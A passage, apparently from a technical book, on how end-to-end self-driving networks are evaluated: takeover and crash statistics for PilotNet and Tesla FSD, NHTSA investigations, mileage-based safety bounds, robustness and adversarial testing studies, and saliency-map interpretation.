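Road tests usually measure how far or how long a system drives before something goes wrong, but projects differ in what they count as a failure. DAVE, the small off-road truck that preceded NVIDIA's work, averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. Its tests could count crashes because a half-metre truck can hit a fence without hurting anyone. In a full-sized car on a public road, a safety driver takes over before a crash, so later tests count takeovers instead.

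DAVE-2 scored about 98% on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. The score counts six seconds for each takeover, so 98% means about one takeover every five kilometres at 60 km/h. Bojarski and colleagues also let the car steer for 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without a takeover.

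By mid-2020, the best version of PilotNet averaged about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers. It used one forward camera and no lidar, radar or maps, so Bojarski and colleagues cautioned that the figure was not directly comparable to most other published ones. It is hard to compare even with DAVE-2's roughly 5 km. Highways have gentle bends and no crossing traffic, so the increase does not mean that the network had become a hundred times better. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver, since nervous drivers step in sooner.

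Training on the test course can also improve a result. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the NVIDIA team trained PilotNet on recordings of the demonstration course made during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course. The team quickly retrained the network on the new surroundings, and it then drove well with hundreds of passengers during the event.

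Former Tesla employees told Reuters (2026) about similar preparation for a demonstration in October 2024. Tesla showed about 20 prototypes of its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, driving around a film studio lot. For weeks beforehand, they said, staff drove the route every night from 6 p.m. until dawn to record it. Other workers spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings in the video.

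### The systems on the road in 2026

| System | Who supervises | How much is end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | The driver | One network from cameras to steering and acceleration, by Tesla's account |
| Tesla robotaxis | Remote staff, and a monitor in the front seat of some cars | Tesla's self-driving software, with extra training for the service area |
| Wayve | A driver on board in Uber's London rides | Sensor data to driving decisions, but the internal design is unclear |
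| comma.ai's openpilot | The driver | One network from cameras to curvature and acceleration |
| Waymo | Nobody at the wheel | Jointly trained parts, with maps and a separate safety check |

Much of the public evidence concerns FSD. Reuters reports that it is widely regarded as able to handle many driving situations, sometimes for long periods. Reuters also interviewed a former Tesla engineer and nine former data labelers, who marked up video from customers' cars to help train the software. They described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, stop for school buses or brake on motorway exits. In one clip, a Tesla hit a concrete wall.

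Reuters did not see these videos, and the labelers watched only the clips that managers assigned to them. Their accounts are therefore evidence that such failures happened, but not of how often. A better guide would be the distance between driver interventions, which Tesla displayed on screens in the labelers' Utah office. One former employee said it rose and fell without consistent improvement. With each software update, some kinds of driving got better and others got worse.

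NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is also investigating dozens of reports that cars using FSD drove through red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. The investigation began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Nearly a year later, the city had only about 50 of them, and Reuters reporters still saw human monitors in some front seats. Two former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed the Austin service area for months before the launch, and that labelers marked its traffic lights, signs and other features in the video. The Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's approach needs no detailed local maps, but if these accounts are accurate,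 the Austin record is weak evidence of how the same software would drive in a city where Tesla had not done this work.

Tesla extended its robotaxi service to Dallas and Houston in April 2026. Reuters reporters who tried it there waited a long time for cars, and on three rides in Dallas the car stopped about 15 minutes' walk from a destination inside the advertised area. These problems concern the quality of the service more than its safety. On 9 October, NHTSA confirmed that it was reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. According to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*, the petition relies on a handful of reports and three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

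Wayve told Reuters that it has successfully tested its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). This is evidence that the system can drive in many places, but calculating a failure rate would require the distance driven and the number of takeovers. Wayve's larger deployments are still plans. They include the Nissan people-mover due by March 2028 and a project, announced in June, to use Wayve's system in Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network.

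### Tesla's safety statistics

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car on FSD as ten times safer. That figure combined FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and less sophisticated system for highways. Tesla dropped the Autopilot data in November, and now says on its website that FSD is seven times safer than the average human driver. In Tesla's statistics, this means seven times as many miles between crashes, or roughly 85% fewer crashes per mile.

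Reuters examined the method and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it. Ten of them considered it misleading marketing rather than a serious study.

The largest problem they found was that Tesla counted two different kinds of crash. It counted crashes that set off an airbag for its own cars, but for other drivers it used federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, instead used the airbag crashes recorded in the same federal data, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

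Tesla's newer claim still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If this mismatch inflates the claim by the same factor Benedetti calculated from the older data, the claimed figure of seven would fall to about 2.3. This estimate is rough because the older data included Autopilot.

He did not conclude that FSD is three times safer either, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old. Newer cars from almost every maker have features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, which prevent crashes whether or not a network is steering.

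The roads also differ, because people use FSD mostly on highways, according to Tesla's own data, and crashes per mile are much rarer there than on city streets. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all cars have 5 airbag crashes per 10 million highway miles and 20 per 10 million city miles. A driver who splits their miles evenly between the two has an average of 12.5. If nine in ten FSD miles are on highways, the average for FSD is 6.5. FSD would then appear nearly twice as safe even if the software made no difference. Drivers can also switch it off when traffic gets complicated, and research shows that they often avoid driver assistance in such situations.

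Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 160 metres in five seconds and 940 metres in 30. The five-second window lowers Tesla's count and can miss a crash in which FSD put the car in danger and the driver took over more than five seconds before impact but failed to avoid the collision. The 30-second window may include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD.

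Tesla's count may miss some crashes. In a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that, according to Tesla's own safety report, poor mobile coverage or damage to the car's communication equipment can prevent the company from receiving data about an event. The worst crashes are the most likely to destroy that equipment. The senators are critics of Tesla, and much of their letter repeats the Reuters findings.

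People supervise FSD, so Tesla is comparing drivers who have the software with drivers who do not. Even if the roads, cars and crash types matched perfectly, this comparison would not show how safely the software drives without supervision. Tesla also estimates that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. That figure assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every US vehicle, including freight lorries and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

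Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. Its website warns that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The criticisms do not show that FSD makes driving more dangerous, and some of the threefold difference Benedetti found may be due to FSD itself. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret, so outside researchers cannot separate FSD's effect from those of newer cars, easier roads and watchful drivers.

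Waymo's method avoids several of these problems. Its cars have no driver whose corrections could hide the software's mistakes. The company compares them with human-driven cars in the same cities, adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, and counts the same kind of crash for both. It works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. But Waymo does not rely only on cameras and a single network, so its results are not evidence of how safe such a system would be.

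### NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's defects office opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a step it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers the estimated 3,203,754 vehicles that have FSD, whether or not they have failed. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

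NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews poor-visibility crashes involving FSD, which relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added "degradation detection" software, which is meant to recognise when the camera images have become too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

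A late warning is a serious fault in a supervised system, because the driver may have no other sign that the software is failing. Drivers can often see that it is foggy, but it is much harder for them to tell that the camera system no longer detects the car in front.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine such crashes. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents.

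On 2 July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for, among other things:

- the miles driven each month since July 2024 with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand
- details of every poor-visibility crash in which FSD was on during the last 15 seconds
- the greatest distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
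- all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"
- tests of "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the glare problem

In the letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. The mileage figures would be especially useful because the agency needs them to work out how often such crashes happen.

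The agency still calls the fault an "alleged defect". The timeline that Digital Trends published after a crash in mid-October lists no recall from this investigation and no decision to close it.

### Fatal crashes reported in late 2026

US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA publishes these reports, and in 2026 the news site Electrek matched several of Tesla's to fatal crashes already known from police and local news.

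Two of the crashes happened near Naples, Florida. Early on 31 May, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on Interstate 75 and a man who had stopped to help its driver. He and two of the Tesla's passengers died. Tesla recorded a speed of 71 mph before the crash, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* (2026). On 30 September, a Model X left the road, hit a traffic-light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. The police have not determined the cause, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* (2026). In October, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) reported that another Tesla had crossed the central reservation of Route 55 and killed a man.

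Two older crashes came to light in the same way. In October 2025, a Tesla stopped in a traffic lane on a Florida motorway, and another did the same in Arizona later that month. Other vehicles hit the stopped cars, and both Tesla drivers died.

Tesla's reports on these crashes confirm that a driver-assistance system was on, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was FSD or Autopilot, so it is unclear how many of the crashes involved Tesla's end-to-end network. For the two motorway stops, Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, found that Tesla had blacked out the crash description, the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. Tesla treats all three as confidential business information.

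A system that was on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. Electrek suggested that the two stopped cars might have braked for obstacles that did not exist. But TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* points out that the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep, and the software may have stopped the cars because they were not responding.

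Describing FSD as "engaged" can be misleading, as a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June shows. A Model 3 with FSD on ran off the end of a residential street at over 70 mph and hit a house, killing someone inside. Data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

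In other cases, the only evidence that FSD was on is the driver's own statement. On 13 October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed whether FSD was active, according to Digital Trends.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered further filings, but news stories about these crashes overlap, so their counts can't simply be added together. Electrek has counted 4,669 Tesla reports since 2019, of which 69 are marked as fatal. That total combines Autopilot with FSD and includes crashes that neither system caused. It can't be converted into a crash rate because there is no matching mileage figure.

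### What can mileage prove?

On US roads, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Deaths are so rare that a self-driving car can go a very long way without one and still be more dangerous than the average human driver.

Suppose deaths happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then

chance of no deaths = e^(−λn)

This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n miles without a death would have been less than 5% likely. So after n miles with no deaths, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

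DAVE-2 drove 10 miles on the parkway without a takeover, which by the same rule shows only that its takeover rate there was probably below 3 per 10 miles, or one every 3.3 miles.

Showing with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below one per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
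|---|---|---|
| Below the human average | 300 million | 474 million |
| Below half the average | 600 million | 949 million |
| Below one-seventh of the average | 2.1 billion | 3.3 billion |

If Tesla's 50 or so Austin robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day, they would take 164 years to cover 300 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, but that is still too few to determine from deaths alone how its safety compares with that of human drivers. At the average death rate for human driving, about two people would die over that distance, and the chance of no deaths would be about one in seven.

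This is a good reason to count less severe crashes, as Waymo does. If a certain kind of crash happens once every million miles, three million miles without one would be enough. But a car could have fewer minor crashes than people do and still be worse in the rare situations that kill.

If all 1.7 million of Tesla's FSD customers used the system for 20 miles a day, they would drive 300 million miles in nine days. The number of miles is therefore less in doubt than what they measure.

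A car supervised by a human driver crashes when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it, or when the driver causes the crash. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would kill someone once every million miles, and drivers catch 99 of every 100 such mistakes. There would be one death per 100 million miles, the same as the human average. Without the drivers, the death rate would be a hundred times higher. The share of mistakes that drivers catch can also fall as the software improves, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely needs correcting.

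**Software updates.** The rule of three assumes a constant death rate, but each update may change it. Suppose three versions of a system each drive 100 million miles without a death. If all three are equally safe, their 300 million miles give an upper limit of one death per 100 million miles. If the newest version drives differently, only its own miles clearly count, and the limit rises to three deaths per 100 million miles. Version 15 of FSD, which Musk says is far larger than its predecessor, may well drive differently. Miles driven by older versions are still some evidence about the new one, since the company and much of the training data are presumably the same, but they don't rule out a new fault.

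**Missing and redacted reports.** The calculation also assumes that every death is reported. If only half were, 300 million miles with no reported deaths would put the true rate below two per 100 million miles, rather than below one. When Tesla redacts the software version from a crash report, outsiders cannot match the crash to the miles driven by that version, and often cannot tell whether FSD was involved.

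NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how far their cars have driven with these systems on. The agency regards its crash reports as an early warning of defects and does not adjust them for distance, so a maker with many cars on the road may have more reports than a maker with few, even if its cars are safer. Markey and Blumenthal have asked the agency to collect mileage, road type and operating conditions along with each company's crashes.

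## Which road conditions and images make the network steer wrongly?

Crash and takeover counts show how often a system fails, but rarely which part of the scene caused the failure. To find out, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the weather or an object beside the road, and check whether the steering changes when it shouldn't or fails to change when it should.

### Light and surroundings the training data lacked

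DAVE, the half-metre off-road truck, avoided fences and table legs, and strongly patterned ground did not mislead it. But Bojarski and colleagues recalled in 2020 that it often steered wrongly when the sun was in view, and seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was near the horizon. They did not give a cause. Perhaps open ground was usually brighter than the obstacles in the training images, so the network learned to head for bright areas. DAVE-2's images left out the sky, which removes the sun but not its glare on the road or windscreen.

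At the 2017 Las Vegas demonstration, PilotNet, which had trained on rainy-day recordings of the course, drove worse in sunshine and failed to stay in its lanes once the fencing and banners changed. Presumably the network had learned to steer partly by the fencing, which had been a reliable guide in the recordings.

Retraining on site fixed both problems, which was practical because the team knew what had changed and could refilm a short closed course. Retraining this way for every new fence on public roads would be impossible.

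### Searching for errors by computer

A computer can alter thousands of recorded images to imitate new conditions, but someone would normally have to work out the right steering for each. Three research tools avoid that work. All used driving video from Udacity, an online school that ran a self-driving contest.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares three versions of the DAVE-2 design trained on the same video. Its tool starts with an image on which the networks agree. It uses backpropagation to calculate how the pixels, rather than the weights, affect each network's output, then changes the image step by step until one network disagrees with the others. In the main test, it could only make the whole image lighter or darker.

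DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network from 2,000 starting images. In one example, a network correctly turned left but turned right, towards a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues warned that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because tiny changes to an image that causes one disagreement can produce many more with the same cause.

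DeepTest needs only one network. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest. Their software added rain, fog or blur, changed the brightness or contrast, or moved the picture slightly. None of this should change the steering much, so the human driver's steering in the original image still served as the answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing: they check how the output should change when the input changes, without needing a new correct answer. The network's steering counted as an error if

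(driver's steering − network's steering on the altered image)² > λ × network's mean squared error on the original images

With λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. The Rambo network made 4,112 of the fog errors, and the Chauffeur network made 650 of the rain errors. The researchers checked the images and judged 130 of the reported errors to be false alarms.

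The number of errors depends heavily on the tolerance. Raising λ from 1 to 10, which allows a steering error about three times as large, cut the number of errors in rain from 6,133 to 63. In fog the number fell less sharply, from 9,018 to 2,801, which means many of the errors in fog were large.

DeepXplore and DeepTest also look for images that activate as many of a network's units as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of a program. Ten random driving images strongly activated fewer than 4% of the units in each driving network that DeepXplore tested. It is unclear whether activating more units reveals more kinds of driving behaviour. DeepTest found a correlation of 0.78 between the share of active units and the steering angle for one network, but only about −0.1 for the other two.

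Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather images looked unrealistic, since the rain was little more than lines drawn over a dry scene. They trained an image-generating network on online videos of heavy snow and rain, then used it to add that weather to recorded highway scenes. They counted the frames in which the added weather changed a driving network's steering by more than a set angle.

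| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the contest, so a better score on ordinary recordings did not mean steadier steering in bad weather. Autumn's rain figures look odd, because every change over 10 degrees was also over 40. Zhang and colleagues suggested that Autumn did badly because it had no memory of earlier frames. Alternatively, repainting the images may have scrambled the apparent motion between them, which Autumn uses to steer. DeepRoad also compares a network only with itself, so a network that always steered straight ahead would pass.

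It is unclear how many of these errors would matter on a road, because no network drove in any of the three studies and the counts do not show whether the bad frames were isolated or consecutive. The most worrying errors are the large ones that still count as errors under a loose tolerance, such as Rambo's in fog. This kind of search also cannot rule out further errors, so other researchers try to prove guarantees for whole ranges of fog and darkness.

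### Scenes altered on purpose

Someone could also alter a scene to mislead a network. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) put a specially printed billboard, about 1.8 by 1.2 metres, beside a straight campus road. They filmed it from a passing car and ran a network of the DAVE-2 type on the video. The average change in steering ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees, depending on the weather and on which of two designs was on the billboard. The change exceeded 19.8 degrees in 268 of 900 frames. At 20 mph, an error of that size would take the car a metre off its line in a third of a second.

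A person drove the car throughout, so this was an open-loop test. If the network had been steering, the car might have recovered or drifted into a worse position.

In separate tests on recorded scenes, one version of the network was less affected than the others. Zhou and colleagues credited dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training so that the network cannot depend too much on a few of them, and cropping the training images to show only the road. But this version also had fewer layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either one. In one scene, its steering still changed by 25 degrees on average.

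Altered road surfaces can also make a car steer wrongly. Sato, Shen and colleagues tested such surfaces on openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020). At the time, openpilot used a network to find the lane and a conventional controller to steer, so it was not end-to-end in the narrow sense. In simulations based on 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the altered surface took the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them. This took about 0.9 seconds on average, while drivers typically need 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. Leaving the lane meant moving 74 centimetres sideways on a highway, or 29 on a local road.

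In a driving simulator, every run ended in a collision with a barrier or an oncoming lorry. Sato and colleagues also replayed the misled steering in a real car with automatic emergency braking switched on. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, and the braking never came on. They did not drive a real car over an altered surface. An earlier demonstration did this with a Tesla Model S, and false road markings led the car towards the adjacent lane, according to *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

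Sato and colleagues tried to defend against the attack by filtering the camera image in five ways, such as blurring it or adding random noise. Any filter strong enough to reduce the attack's effect also made the car leave its lane on some unaltered roads. They thought checking the detected lane against a detailed map or lidar was more promising, but did not test this. Tesla's FSD and other camera-only systems have no lidar for such a check.

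Newer planners such as DiffusionDrive, which is built on a diffusion model, are vulnerable too. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that adding a specially designed pattern to recorded scenes from NAVSIM raised the share of DiffusionDrive's paths that came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. A random pattern had no consistent effect in the one drive where the researchers tried it, so ordinary posters or graffiti are probably less dangerous. However, in NAVSIM the planner plans only once per scene, and *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested manipulated scenes with an end-to-end system actually in control.

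### Unfamiliar scenes

A good planner can fail badly even in scenes nobody has tampered with. DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, but *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) found that it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4%. In those scenes it hit something, left the road or went in the wrong direction. *DriveSafer* added training penalties for unsafe paths and a final step that chooses the safest of several similar paths. These changes cut the number of zero scores to 340, mostly by keeping the car on the road. The average score rose by only 2.2 points, so an average can obscure both serious failures and progress in reducing them.

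NAVSIM does not show which feature of a scene caused a failure. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) was designed to show this, using 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains something that was not in the models' training data, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table shows the share of routes each system completed without an offence.

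| System | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The seven learned models succeeded 22.8% less often on average. The rule-based program's result shows that the routes are passable, but it doesn't show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises, because the program receives exact information from the simulator and the researchers had extended it to handle these scenes.

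For the four best learned models, the size of the loss depended on what the scene required. On a measure that combines driving score and success rate, they lost:

- 53.6% when they needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road
- 33.6% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout
- 7.2% when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar

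They did best when the new object was irrelevant and they only had to keep driving.

Some failures had little to do with poor vision. PlanT receives the exact position of every object, yet its combined score fell by 69.5% when lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. TransFuser++ has lidar, but it drove into walls across the road, as did the other three models. Most of these walls had a picture of a road printed on them, and SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture.

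Some models had learned to change lanes at roadworks in response to something that usually accompanies an obstacle, rather than to the obstacle itself. TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT's fell from 100 to 0 when they left the sign but removed the cones. These failures resemble the earlier example of the network that brakes only when the dashboard light comes on.

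Other results were less alarming. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often treated deer and zebras as pedestrians and stopped for them, but they tended to miss pigs and crocodiles. The share of routes on which SimLingo committed a stop-sign offence rose from 6% to 33% when snow or stickers partly covered the signs. However, this was mainly because it stopped too far before the line.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that these figures carry over to real roads. CARLA reuses a small set of objects and situations, so models trained there have unusually little variety to learn from. Fail2Drive did not test commercial end-to-end systems, which are trained on far more varied driving.

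### Does more varied data help?

DeepTest provides some direct evidence that retraining a network on difficult conditions helps it handle them. Tian and colleagues retrained one network, Epoch, on its original data plus two-thirds of their artificial fog and rain images, then tested it on the remaining third. Its squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Its error on unaltered images also fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. But this was an easy test, because the training and test images came from the same recording and had the same artificial weather. The Las Vegas retraining has a similar limitation. In both cases, the network improved on troublesome conditions that engineers had added to its training data, but neither result shows that it would handle conditions they hadn't thought to add.

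In the simulator study of the inertia problem, adding recordings helped less and less because most of them repeated the same simple situations. Learning from text and images outside driving may add variety, but the Fail2Drive results are mixed. Of two systems built on language models, SimLingo had one of the largest drops in performance, while Orion had the smallest but completed only about half of the familiar routes.

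Some failures may also start with the camera. Glare or fog can hide a vehicle from it, as may have happened in some of the FSD crashes that US regulators are investigating. More training cannot recover detail missing from the image, though it might still teach the system to slow down.

Another approach leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its unsafe commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule-based guard nearly halved the performance loss of a newer TransFuser model on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes.

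## Can we find out why the network steered as it did?

Changing a scene can show that a fence or a patch of fog altered the steering. To learn how the network processed the fence, researchers have to examine its internal calculations, and they began with feature maps.

The maps from DAVE-2's early layers outlined an unpaved road but were mostly noise for a forest. Bojarski and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had learned to detect useful road features from the steering signal alone. The two pictures support a weaker conclusion, because any filter that responds to edges will outline a road that is lighter than the grass beside it, and the maps do not show whether later layers use that outline to steer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that edge maps can look sensible to people and still be unrelated to a model's decision.

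### PilotNet's saliency maps

In 2017 the NVIDIA group published a way to make a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. Bojarski and colleagues calculated it from the five convolutional layers:

1. Average all the feature maps in each layer. The fifth layer's 64 maps become a single map, one row high and 18 columns wide.
2. Enlarge the top layer's average map to the size of the layer below, by copying each value across the patch it came from and adding any copies that overlap.
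3. Multiply the enlarged map by the lower layer's average map, position by position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the result, layer by layer, down to the size of the camera image.
5. Rescale the final map so that its values run from 0 to 1.

If the enlarged map has a value of 0.6 at some position and the layer below has an average of 0.5 there, the product is 0.3. If that average is zero, so is the product. So a pixel stays bright only if every layer responded at that position. The upper layers respond to larger patterns, and the lower layers locate them precisely.

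The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars, but not the nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing. They highlighted parked cars on a street without markings and the grass at the edge of another road. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, though as far as the group knew, the training data had never included that kind of vehicle.

To check that such regions controlled the steering, the group took 200 images and marked every pixel above a threshold on the saliency map. They then widened the marked area by 30 pixels, because each position in the upper layers draws on a wide patch of the image. They shifted only the marked area sideways, then only the rest, then the whole image, and recorded the median change in 1/r each time. Shifting the marked area changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting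 the rest had a much smaller effect.

This is better evidence than the maps, because the group changed the image and measured the result. But expanding by 30 pixels turns a single marked pixel into a square 61 pixels wide, in an image only 66 rows high, so the marked area may have covered much of the road. The group did not report how much of the image this area covered, or compare it with an equally large area chosen by a simpler rule, such as an edge detector. The test also moved all the marked objects together, so it cannot separate the effect of a lane line from that of a parked car.

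### What a saliency map leaves out

One sanity check for such maps replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. This makes the network's output useless, so a map that explains that output should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, reports that maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized.

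*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a second check, in which researchers train a network on randomly shuffled labels and see whether the maps still highlight the right objects. It treats both checks as minimum requirements, so a method that passes them may still mislead. Failing them is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends partly on the task, and describes tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation did equally well.

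PilotNet's method computes its saliency map from the convolutional layers alone. It leaves out the fully connected layers, which turn the visual features into a steering command and hold nearly half of DAVE-2's weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers would make the car leave the road but would not change the saliency map. For the same reason, the map cannot show whether a highlighted object pushed the steering left or right.

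A saliency map also shows where the network responded, but not what it responded to there. When PilotNet learned to follow the distortions in artificially shifted images, it could use the lean of a lamp post as a clue. A lamp post highlighted on the map would look the same whether the network was using its position or its lean. The team found this fault by watching the network drive in the simulator. Bojarski and colleagues do not mention saliency maps in their account of the investigation, although they recommend them elsewhere for finding hidden bugs.

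The maps can still carry useful information about a network's weaknesses. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) used a weakly trained PilotNet so that it would make plenty of mistakes. They trained a second network to predict the size of PilotNet's steering error from its saliency maps, and a third to predict it from the camera images. They counted an error of more than five degrees as a failure.

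| Steering-wheel angle | Failures caught from saliency maps | Failures caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The saliency maps helped most in gentle driving, where failures are probably hardest to anticipate, but the predictor still missed more than half of them. Mohseni and colleagues did not report how often it raised false alarms, which matters because a predictor that raised the alarm on every frame would catch every failure but be useless to a driver.

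### Networks designed for inspection

Other researchers built the explanation into the network. An attention-based network calculates a weight for each part of the image and uses these weights to combine the parts, so engineers can display the weights directly. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) lists a 2017 driving network by Kim and Canny among the early examples. A large weight shows that a region counted heavily in the calculation, but not how it affected the steering.

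In 2020 researchers from MIT and two Austrian institutes built a small controller called a "neural circuit policy". Its convolutional layers passed their output to 19 artificial neurons, wired in a pattern inspired by the nervous system of a tiny worm. People could study the 19 neurons one at a time, much as Pomerleau had studied ALVINN's five hidden units, but the convolutional layers were no easier to interpret than PilotNet's.

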